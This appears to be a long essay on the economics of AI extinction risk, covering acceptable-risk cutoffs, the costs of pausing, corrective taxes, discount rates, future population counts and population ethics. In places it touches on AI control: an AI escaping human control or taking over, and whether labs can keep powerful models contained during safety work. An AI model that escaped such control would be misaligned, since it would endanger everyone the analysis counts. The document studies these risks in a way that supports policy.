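An AI that could raise growth to 10% would probably also speed up medicine. If it halved the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, even someone with a risk aversion of 3 should accept an extinction risk of about 25%. The ceiling on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to longer life, which adds years instead of making each year richer. Jones reasons that people care about their total risk of dying, not whether they die of cancer or AI.

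The 25% figure follows from the discount rate. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. Even if extra consumption is worth nothing, it takes a 25% chance of losing that future to cancel the gain.

A 1% death rate gives people another 100 years to live on average, which is too long. If they have 40 years left, as in the rest of this calculation of damages, and risk aversion is 2, the value of the future without AI is about 182 years' consumption, close to the $10 million VSL. The cutoff for growth alone hardly changes, at 5.6%, but the cutoff when AI halves the death rate rises to about 40%, because people with less time left gain more from living longer.

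### Whose lives the cutoff counts

These results treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones says that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. In his formula, births matter only through the difference between pure time preference and the birth rate, and he sets that difference at 1%. The same cutoffs therefore apply to a planner who counts only people now alive and has a time preference of 1%, and to one who counts everyone who will ever be born, with births of 1% a year, and has a time preference of 2%. Even for the second planner, roughly 85% of the future's value falls within the next century, so extinction is little worse than the deaths of the people it kills.

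Giving later generations more weight lowers the cutoffs if AI only makes people richer. When Jones reduces the total discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a risk aversion of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a risk aversion of 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero.

If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff to about 91%. The birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner values all the extra people. If births fell as much as deaths, there would be no extra people, and a planner who counts everyone equally would return to the lower cutoffs. Jones also considers a milder case, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population then doubles once, and the acceptable risk is 50%.

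So the high cutoffs depend on either a planner who counts only the living or a future in which longer lives mean more people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept higher ones.

### What a delay costs

About 3.1 million Americans die each year. The policy in the running example prevents 340,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur in 40 days. If AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, an 80-day delay would cancel the policy's benefit. But disease mostly kills old people. If a cure gave each of them 14.5 more years, as many as a typical Covid victim had left, and each victim of extinction would lose 40, the break-even delay would be about seven months, counting years of life instead of deaths.

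Jones's model can include lost growth as well. On his assumptions, and if the remaining risk is small, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a thousand is worth a delay of at most:

| Risk aversion | AI only raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 days | 32 days |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 11 months | 9 weeks |

With halved death rates and a risk aversion of 2, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.65 percentage points to be worthwhile.

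In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers much larger medical benefits. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, noting that 170,000 people die worldwide every day. He counts only people now alive. If success would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately would increase their expected years of life as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

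Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom recommends much more caution. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by about two more percentage points, but during that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, or 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate.

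The 1,400-year figure is a guess about medicine that nobody has invented, and it accounts for most of the willingness to risk extinction. The waiting times are more useful because they depend mainly on how fast safety improves and how many people die in the meantime.

Houlden tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause improves welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster development can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and a richer society spends more on safety. They make exceptions for sufficiently extreme policy failures, and a race between companies that ignore the harm to outsiders might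 be one.

### Waiting when harm is irreversible

A delay can be valuable even if nobody does any safety work during it, because people may learn how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of $100 billion and a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $40 billion on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful but reduce the gain by $5 billion, society could adopt it only if it were safe. Waiting would then be worth 90% of $95 billion, or $85.5 billion, so it is the better choice even though adopting the technology now passes a cost-benefit test.

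Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the adoption of a new technology across many sectors of the economy. They find that adoption should be gradual, speeding up as society learns about the risks. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all of the damage adopt too fast. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two economists favor a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

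The argument depends on getting a warning before the irreversible harm. Tests and smaller accidents could provide one, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it. If people learn mainly by using AI, they also learn less by waiting. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Joshua Gans's finding that learning through adoption generally favors faster adoption.

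### Slower AI measured in lost services

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures the cost of safety by the AI services that customers lose. His model covers the 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the model, a company working at full speed uses 50% of its computing power to improve its models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. He assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI, taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

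In one policy, customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during those 18 months, and the company spends the computing power this frees on safety, most heavily at the start. This lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts smaller. The loss is only 0.37% of the value of five years' services, and nothing is delayed. Taking computing power from model development instead would give safety research more time, but customers would wait longer for better AI and for the computing power that developers no longer need once the work is finished. If customers could use all of that power, finishing development would raise the value of their services by 64%, and taking the power for safety research from customers loses less value. If they could use none of it, finishing would add only 13%, and taking some from development loses less.

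Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a stricter policy. The company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule, starting a year late. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of five years' services.

Gan does not convert the services into dollars or weigh them against the risk. As a generous upper limit, suppose they are worth as much as the entire output of the United States, $145 trillion over five years. Losing 13% of that would cost $19 trillion. If a year's delay also meant AI failed to prevent half of that year's American deaths, the cost would rise by about $15 trillion, to $34 trillion. This equals the value of lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Gan's policy lowers the chance of losing control by 67 points, so it would easily be worth that cost even if only a small part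 of that reduction were real, or if losing control only sometimes led to extinction.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Bostrom favors moving quickly to very capable AI and pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's baseline, a pause is most valuable at the start, and one that starts after about month 16 increases the risk, because the AI already in use is dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. If stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings lose their value, Gan finds that it is best to start the pause in month 9. The best time also depends on whether a company can keep a powerful model safely contained while studying it.

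### Gross or net damage

A government deciding whether to allow AI at all needs to weigh all its benefits against all its harms. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, faster growth is worth 16.7 years of consumption per person, while a 1% risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 3.4 years. The benefit exceeds the harm at that risk, but not at 5%.

A corrective tax is different, because the company's revenue already includes what customers pay for the benefits. Suppose training a model raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, which does $3.4 billion of expected damage to Americans. With a $3.4 billion tax, a company will train the model only if it expects to earn more than that from it. If officials subtracted the company's expected earnings from the tax, they would count those benefits twice. A company expecting to earn $2 billion would then owe only $1.4 billion and would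 go ahead, even though the model does more harm than good.

The tax should leave out harm to the people who make the decision, since they already have reason to consider it. This hardly changes the figure for extinction. If a company has 5,000 owners and employees, their lives account for $50 billion of the $3.4 quadrillion. Customers' deaths still belong in the tax, even though customers choose to buy the product, because almost all of the risk added by one person's subscription falls on other people.

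Officials should subtract from the tax any benefits that the company can't charge for, such as discoveries that other firms copy. If the model brings $1 billion of these, the right tax on training it is $2.4 billion. Such benefits could be very large, since AI companies would probably capture only part of the growth that Jones describes. They might even exceed the expected damage, which would turn a tax on computing power into a subsidy. A charge on the risk itself would avoid this problem. A company could lower its bill by making the same model safer, without giving up the benefits, and the charge could stay at the full $3.4 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction. But a regulator would have to measure each model's risk, and nobody can yet do that with anything like this precision.

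## How the number of future people and the discount rate change the figure

The $3.4 quadrillion loss from extinction covers only Americans alive today. If people in later centuries count too, the loss depends on how many of them there would be and how much less a life counts the further it is in the future. With published values for these two inputs, the loss ranges from tens of quadrillions of dollars to a 66-digit dollar figure.

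Take the whole world, since nobody knows what countries will exist in a thousand years. At $10 million each, the deaths of the 8.2 billion people now alive would be a loss of $82 quadrillion. (Using the American value for everyone is a simplification.) Spread evenly over 40 years, $10 million is $250,000 per life-year, so a year of life for all of humanity is worth about $2 quadrillion. If the population and the value of a life-year never change, the present value of all future years is that yearly amount divided by the discount rate. In the same way, a bank account that pays 1% must hold $205 to pay out $2.05 a year forever:

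$2.05 quadrillion ÷ 0.01 = $205 quadrillion

At a rate of zero, the total is infinite unless humanity ends at some point. Other rates give these losses:

| Discount rate | Loss at $250,000 per life-year | Loss with the life-year adjusted to the rate | Share of the loss after the first century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $29 quadrillion | $88 quadrillion | 0.1% |
| 3% | $68 quadrillion | $118 quadrillion | 5% |
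| 2% | $103 quadrillion | $150 quadrillion | 14% |
| 1% | $205 quadrillion | $250 quadrillion | 37% |
| 0.1% | $2.05 quintillion | $2.09 quintillion | 90% |

At discount rates of 3% and 7%, the $250,000 column puts the loss of everyone who will ever live below $82 quadrillion, the figure for losing only the people alive today. These totals are too low because the VSL already reflects how people discount their own later years. Dividing it by 40 undiscounted years and then discounting the result counts the delay twice. The adjusted column instead spreads the $10 million over discounted years, as US health officials do, which makes a life-year worth $433,000 at 3%. The correction matters less as the discount rate falls, and at low rates it makes almost no difference.

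The policy in the running example lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, so it is worth a thousandth of each loss. Worldwide, that is $82 trillion for the living alone. Including future people raises it to $205 trillion at a 1% discount rate and about $2 quadrillion at 0.1%. For Americans alone, including an equal number of successors raises the value from $3.4 trillion to $8.5 trillion at 1% and $85 trillion at 0.1%.

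A shrinking population has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the number of people fell by 0.5% a year, the $2.05 quintillion total at a 0.1% discount rate would drop to about $340 quadrillion. If the population grew by 0.5% a year forever, the total at that discount rate would be infinite.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build the discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published the theory behind it in 1928:

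r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for money, ρ is pure time preference, η is risk aversion and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Pure time preference gives later well-being less weight only because it is later. The growth term, ηg, gives later dollars less weight because richer people will receive them. With 2% growth, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. If η is 1, an extra dollar will then do about a seventh as much good as now. With ρ at 1%, the discount rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%.

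The growth term applies to money but not to well-being, because an early death is just as bad for someone born in 2126 as for someone born today. Only ρ applies to well-being.

In a dollar calculation, this means the value of life rises over time. Suppose η is 1 and the value of a life-year grows as fast as income, at 2% a year. Discounting dollars at 3% is then equivalent to discounting life-years at 1%, and the loss is $205 quadrillion instead of $68 quadrillion. With η at 2, the discount rate for money rises to 5%, but the same utility function makes the dollar value of a life-year grow by slightly more than 4% a year, so the net rate is still close to ρ. An analyst who discounts at 3% but holds the VSL at today's $10 million lets economic growth reduce the value of future lives through the discount rate, but leaves out the rise in the VSL that would offset this.

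### Whether later well-being should count for less

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones. Many philosophers agree, because a pure time preference of 3% makes one death today as bad as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Nobody thinks that a death in 1526 was millions of times worse than one now, and it is hard to see why the date should matter more for future deaths.

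Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, set ρ at 0.1% a year. He set it above zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate for money was 1.4%.

One objection to a low discount rate is that savers demand interest and investors expect returns of several percent a year. William Nordhaus criticized Stern for choosing a rate far below market returns, because a government that uses such a low rate could pass up investments that would leave future people better off. At 4% a year, $1 grows to $50 in a century. This argument is good for decisions about seawalls but weak when applied to extinction, because nobody would be left to inherit the money.

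Low rates also imply that people today should make very large sacrifices. At 0.1%, a permanent gain worth a thousandth of each year's well-being would justify giving up an entire year's well-being now. People who reject that conclusion can say that they owe more to their own children and grandchildren than to strangers in the distant future. This supports some discounting, but not obviously at a constant annual rate. Someone born in the year 12000 is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 11000, yet at 1% a year the person born later counts for about 1/20,000 as much.

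CEI's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft* calls the discount rate "a normative policy choice made by the analyst". That is true of ρ, but growth is a matter of fact, and economists can at least estimate η from behavior.

### Rates in US guidance

US agencies take their discount rates from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told them to use both 3% and 7%. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3% rate represents society's rate of time preference and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

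*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the 2% discount rate applied to proposed rules from March 2024. That lasted only until early 2025, when the 2003 version of the circular returned. In April 2025, OMB's director also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programs, which uses 7% (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* specifies the same 7% for the government's tally of what deregulation saves. OMB publishes other discount rates each year, but they are for leases and cost-effectiveness studies and don't apply to regulatory analysis (OMB (2026)).

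If a life saved a century from now is valued at $10 million, its present value is $1.4 million at a 2% discount rate, $520,000 at 3% and $12,000 at 7%. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower, positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. An agency pricing extinction could therefore report a figure at 1% alongside those at the required rates, but not a figure at zero.

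### How many people could follow

Estimates of the future population start from how long humanity might last. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes humanity, if it stays on Earth, will survive about a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species, with 11 billion lives per century. That makes about 100 trillion lives, a thousand times as many as have ever been lived. The Global Priorities Institute, a former research center at Oxford, gets the same total in its *Summary* of a related paper by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years with ten billion lives per century.

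Settling space, or creating conscious software that counts morally as people, would enormously increase the number of future people. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses three estimates, depending on how seriously one takes such scenarios. Bostrom's estimates are larger still. The lower one, explained in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, assumes that a tenth of reachable stars have a planet that people could live on, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years.

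| Source | Main assumption | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry; Greaves and MacAskill, restricted | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10^14 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low | A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 10^18 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main | Some chance of wider settlement or digital people | 10^24 |
| Newberry, overall | An average over all scenarios, including digital people | 10^30 |
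| Bostrom, biological | People settle a tenth of reachable stars | 10^35 |
| Bostrom, digital | Reachable resources run simulated human minds | 10^58 |

At $10 million per life, the loss is 10^21 dollars for the first row and 10^65 dollars for the last. But as Newberry notes, Bostrom counts how many people *could* live, while the other rows are probability-weighted averages.

The averages depend almost entirely on the most ambitious scenario. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 lives, whatever one believes about smaller futures. They think ruling out such a future would be overconfident. But nobody has evidence to distinguish a 0.01% chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, and the choice changes the total by a factor of 100 million. The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong at this scale. Newberry reports 10^28 lives for a skeptic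 who gives solar-system settlement a 1-in-10,000 chance and rules out anything larger. The inputs he lists multiply to only about 10^23.

These totals matter little unless the discount rate is close to zero. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 10^-43 of a life today, so most of the people in the table add almost nothing to the damage figure.

Without discounting, counting future people can reverse a budget decision. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of carefully chosen AI safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If only people now alive count, this would prevent 82,000 deaths in expectation. The same money spent on bed nets against malaria, at about $4,000 per life, would save 250,000 people, so bed nets would be the better choice. If 100 trillion future lives also count, the safety work would save a billion lives in expectation,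 4,000 times as many as the bed nets.

The one-in-100,000 figure is presented as conservative, without hard evidence. But counting future people makes precision less important, because safety work would still be as cost-effective as bed nets if it were 4,000 times less effective than estimated.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden question whether extinction deserves special priority over other disasters, even without pure time preference. The answer depends on whether the population recovers after a disaster. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity and the population stays a tenth smaller than it would have been, a tenth of all future people are lost too. At a 0.1% discount rate, the loss would be $205 quadrillion, compared with $8.2 quadrillion for the victims alone.

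### The cost of saving a life-year

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny calculated how counting future generations affects the case for asteroid defense. He assumed that a $20 billion system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, and that if humanity avoided extinction, it would survive another 1.6 million years with about 10 billion people alive at a time.

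- Life-years at stake: 10 billion × 1.6 million = 16 quadrillion.
- Expected life-years saved: 16 quadrillion × 0.5 in a million = 8 billion.
- Cost per life-year: $20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50.

If humanity would last only another 1,000 years, the cost per life-year rises to $4,000. If we count only people now alive, with 40 years left each, it is about $120,000, which is still less than the $250,000 that a life-year is worth at a VSL of $10 million. Asteroid defense is worth its cost in all three cases, but by a very wide margin only in the two with longer futures.

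Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, did a similar calculation for pandemics. They assumed that $250 billion would cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1% of its initial size, with 10 quadrillion life-years at stake. The cost per life-year ranged from about 12 cents to $1,600, depending on how likely such a pandemic is. If only people alive today are counted, the same assumptions give roughly $4,000 to $49 million per life-year, which ranges from clearly cost-effective to far too expensive.

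### If the danger continues

A long future requires humanity to survive every century in it, and not only this one. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

which is always a little less than 1/r. A century of life for 8.2 billion people is worth $205 quadrillion at $250,000 per life-year. With no discounting at all:

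- At a 10% risk per century, humanity can expect 9 more centuries, worth $1.8 quintillion.
- At a 0.1% risk, it can expect 999 more, worth $205 quintillion.

Stern's 0.1% a year comes to about 10% per century. The 0.1% per century is close to an estimated upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reason that humans would probably not have lasted 200,000 years if the natural risk were high, and conclude that it is likely below 1 in 87,000 a year, or 0.11% per century. Their evidence predates nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, so it can't show that the total risk is this low. For humanity to last Newberry's million years on average, the total risk would have to fall to about 0.01% per century.

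The philosopher David Thorstad uses this model in *High risk, low reward* to argue that people who think extinction is likely should value preventing it less than they usually do. If the risk is r per century, surviving this century is worth 1/r centuries, counting this one. A higher risk makes extinction more likely now but also shortens the expected future that would be lost, so the expected loss from this century's risk is always r × 1/r, or one century. Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth $205 quadrillion, and halving it is worth half that, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

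Pessimism about risk lowers the value of a reduction of fixed size. The policy in the running example gains 0.001 × 1/r centuries, where r is the continuing risk per century. That gain is worth $205 quadrillion if r is 0.1%, $2 quadrillion at 10% and $1 quadrillion at 20%. The starting risk made no difference to the policy's value when only living people counted. It matters when future people count too, because Thorstad assumes that a high risk today means a high risk later.

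He also tests assumptions that favor a longer view. If the value of each century grows steadily, with the tenth century from now worth ten times the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth only half a present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century is worth five-ninths of one. Thorstad concludes that reducing the risk may still be valuable, but not astronomically so. Even at 20%, the policy's $1 quadrillion is 12 times the $82 trillion for people now alive, so later generations still account for most of the total.

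### If the danger is temporary

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high now and low later. Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils": humanity has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to prevent it. Surviving the dangerous period would then bring a long, safe future. Thorstad calculates what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk would be worth in that case, measured in centuries of human life. The risk is 20% per century until the danger passes:

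| Risk per century afterward | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the risk stays at 20%, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Its value becomes very large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny.

Thorstad doubts that both will happen. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser and more united, but he answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would make their governments' reason to prevent extinction at most 20 times stronger, which is far too little. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligent AI that controlled the Earth could presumably reach Mars. Thorstad also objects to the argument, from Trammell and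 Aschenbrenner's line of work, that richer societies spend more on safety. He says the original model ties risk to consumption, while the dangers people fear most come from new technology. The model also assumes that governments spend the right amount on safety, which they have not yet done.

He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by giving a single institution the power to manage all other threats. This is a large omission for anyone pricing AI risk, because if the danger comes from one transition to very powerful AI, it could pass within decades. But a long future also depends on surviving every other danger, and an AI that people control could help them build new weapons as easily as defenses.

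Uncertainty about the later extinction risk raises the average value of the future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.1%, the future is worth about $2 quintillion, and at 0.01% it is worth $20 quintillion. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should use the average, $11 quintillion, which corresponds to a rate of 0.018%, much closer to the lower one. A paper by Martin Weitzman, mentioned in the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero*, makes the same point about uncertain discount rates in general, that over long periods the lowest plausible rate has the most influence on the average.

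The same reasoning applies to a temporary danger. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. Surviving this century is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 105 centuries, and the policy in the running example is worth $21 quadrillion, about 20 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Lowering the chance of a safe future from 10% to 1% cuts the policy's value to $3 quadrillion. Officials cannot determine from surveys or historical records which of those two chances to use.

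## Whether people who are never born count as a loss

A regulator can defend valuing a death at $10 million because living people pay to avoid dying. Totals that include future people give each of them the same $10 million, even though nobody pays to avoid never being born. Those totals therefore depend on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The policy in the running example is worth $1 quintillion worldwide if 100 trillion people could still live and each counts in full, but only $82 trillion, about 1/12,000 as much, if only people now alive count.

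### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. He thought the second was much greater, though he expected most people to choose the first. In a passage that Alexandrie and Eden quote, he notes that civilization is a few thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilization's possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be "only a fraction of a second".

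With today's population, the first war would kill 8.1 billion people, and the second would also kill the remaining 82 million. At $10 million per death, the first gap is $81 quadrillion and the second only $820 trillion. To include the future, let F be the number of people who would live later if there were peace, and F′ the number if the survivors of the first war had to start again. Measured in lives:

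first gap = 8.1 billion + (F − F′)

second gap = 82 million + F′

If F is in the trillions, the second gap is larger only when F′ is more than about half of F. Parfit's answer therefore depends on both whether future people count and how well humanity recovers.

### What the argument needs

For the lost future to be the main cost of extinction, four things have to be true:

1. Future lives would be good on balance.
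2. The absence of a good life is a loss.
3. Such losses add up across people without limit.
4. The policy really changes whether those people exist.

The first premise is partly a forecast and partly a judgment about how much suffering matters. If a tenth of future lives are miserable, and each is as bad as a good life is good, the $1 quintillion falls to $800 quadrillion. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the total reaches zero when a quarter of future lives are miserable. On a strict negative utilitarian view, which counts only suffering, losing future generations does not count as a loss.

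The main views in population ethics disagree about the second and third premises.

### Four views and their prices

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more well-being, summed over everyone who ever lives. The best argument for this view starts from the belief, which nearly everyone holds, that it would be bad to create a child who will only suffer. The reason seems to be the suffering that life would contain. By the same reasoning, it should be good to create a life full of good things.

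The hardest case for the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a population of perfectly happy people is worse than a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living. In the utility function from earlier sections, with risk aversion of 2 and a life-year worth 4.5 years' consumption, well-being is 5.5 − 1/C, where C is consumption relative to today's American average. Someone with average consumption scores 4.5, and someone living on a fifth of it, about $11,200 a year, scores 0.5. On the total view, a population ten times as large is enough to outweigh that difference, so 82 billion people living on $11,200 would be a better outcome than 8.2 billion living on $56,000. The function is unreliable at low consumption, though, because it treats life on less than about $10,200 a year as worse than death, and the billions of people who live on less would disagree.

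Person-affecting views avoid this conclusion by holding that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists can't lose anything. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favor "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The simplest version counts only people who will exist whatever we decide, including children born before the danger arrives. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) cites a projection that world population will stay below 9 billion until 2035. For a danger ten years away, the policy would therefore be worth at most about $90 trillion.

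The philosopher John Broome has argued that neutrality about new people is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, or the same child with a much better life. If each option is exactly as good as having no child, then they are equally good, but the second is plainly better for the child.

The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives causes more trouble for anyone setting a price. Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. If happy future lives count for nothing and each miserable one counts as a $10 million loss, preserving humanity can only lower the total value of future lives. With 100 trillion lives to come, preserving humanity becomes harmful overall once more than about one future life in 12,000 is miserable. Defenders of neutrality can reply that happy lives should be able to offset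 miserable ones even though they add nothing by themselves, but then they have to explain why happy lives can cancel the loss and never produce a net gain.

Critical-level views are a compromise in which adding a person improves the outcome only if that person's well-being exceeds a set level, higher than the point where life is barely worth living. This blocks the repugnant conclusion because adding lives just above zero makes the outcome worse. If the critical level is the well-being of someone living on a quarter of today's average consumption, or 1.5 in the function above, a future life at today's standard counts for (4.5 − 1.5)/4.5, or two-thirds of its value on the total view. If the level is set at half of today's consumption, the life counts for only 22%.

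The difficulty with this view is that creating a few people who suffer terribly can be better than creating many people whose lives are decent but fall below the critical level. The choice of level can also change whether the price is positive or negative. If the level is set 1% above today's well-being, each future life at today's standard counts as a small loss, and 100 trillion of these losses outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive.

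Average views rank outcomes by well-being per person. This fits how people often compare countries, by standard of living rather than population. It also avoids the repugnant conclusion. But in an example from Caviola and colleagues, average views imply that a world of ten extremely unhappy people gets better if an eleventh unhappy person is added who suffers slightly less than the others. The value of humanity's survival would also depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they are part of the average.

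The dollar figure depends on how the analyst averages well-being. If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, and future people would be exactly as well off as people have been so far, their absence adds nothing to the loss. The estimate then stays at $82 trillion for an analyst who values the living with the VSL. If the analyst instead averages well-being within each year and adds up the years, as many economic models do, every lost year adds to the loss. With a constant population, the result is the same as on the total view.

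The table gives the policy's worldwide value on each view, assuming 100 trillion future lives at today's standard and no discounting:

| View | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| Total | $1 quintillion |
| Critical level at a quarter of today's consumption | $670 quadrillion |
| Critical level at half of today's consumption | $220 quadrillion |
| Critical level 1% above today's well-being | −$10 quadrillion |
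| Average over all lives, future people at the average | $82 trillion |
| Person-affecting | $82 trillion |
| Person-affecting with the asymmetry, 1% of future lives miserable | −$10 quadrillion |

Discounting narrows these differences. At 1% a year, the total view gives $205 trillion, only two and a half times the person-affecting figure.

### Whether a smaller catastrophe would also shrink the future

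Alexandrie and Eden accept the first three premises for the sake of argument and ask whether extinction is then in a class of its own. They assume that governments already spend sensibly on each danger from the point of view of people now alive. In that case, the long-run value of spending a little more on a danger is proportional to a ratio:

share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

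For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. For a disaster that kills half of humanity, the ratio is close to zero if the population soon recovers, and 1 if it stays at half forever.

Standard population models make different predictions about whether a population recovers from a disaster. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land, becomes richer and has more children, until the population returns to its old size. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays smaller.

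In the third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a shortage of workers raises wages, which has two opposing effects. People can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the second effect is stronger for disasters that kill more than about 13% of people, so the population eventually falls by a larger percentage than the disaster killed. The ratio of these two percentages is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these numbers.

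They are more confident about disasters that kill people and destroy capital together. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the factories, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would not change, and economic models of fertility give no reason for people to have more children, so the population would stay 50% lower.

The same logic makes ordinary lifesaving look astronomically valuable. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost of saving a life at $45,000, made up of $5,000 for bed nets and $40,000 of new capital to keep capital per person from falling. If the extra person makes the population permanently larger by one part in 8 billion, and the future holds 10^24 lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on asteroid detection adds 300,000.

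This calculation combines two assumptions that don't fit together well. The 10^24 comes mostly from futures in which people settle space or live as software. Those populations would probably grow until they ran out of energy or materials, as in the Malthusian model, so one life saved in 2026 would make no difference to their final size. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that AI could bring such limits back. Extinction therefore probably stands out if the future is enormous, but it stands out much less if humanity stays on Earth and birth rates stay low.

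### What people think about extinction

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and his 99% death toll with 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which gap was greater. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

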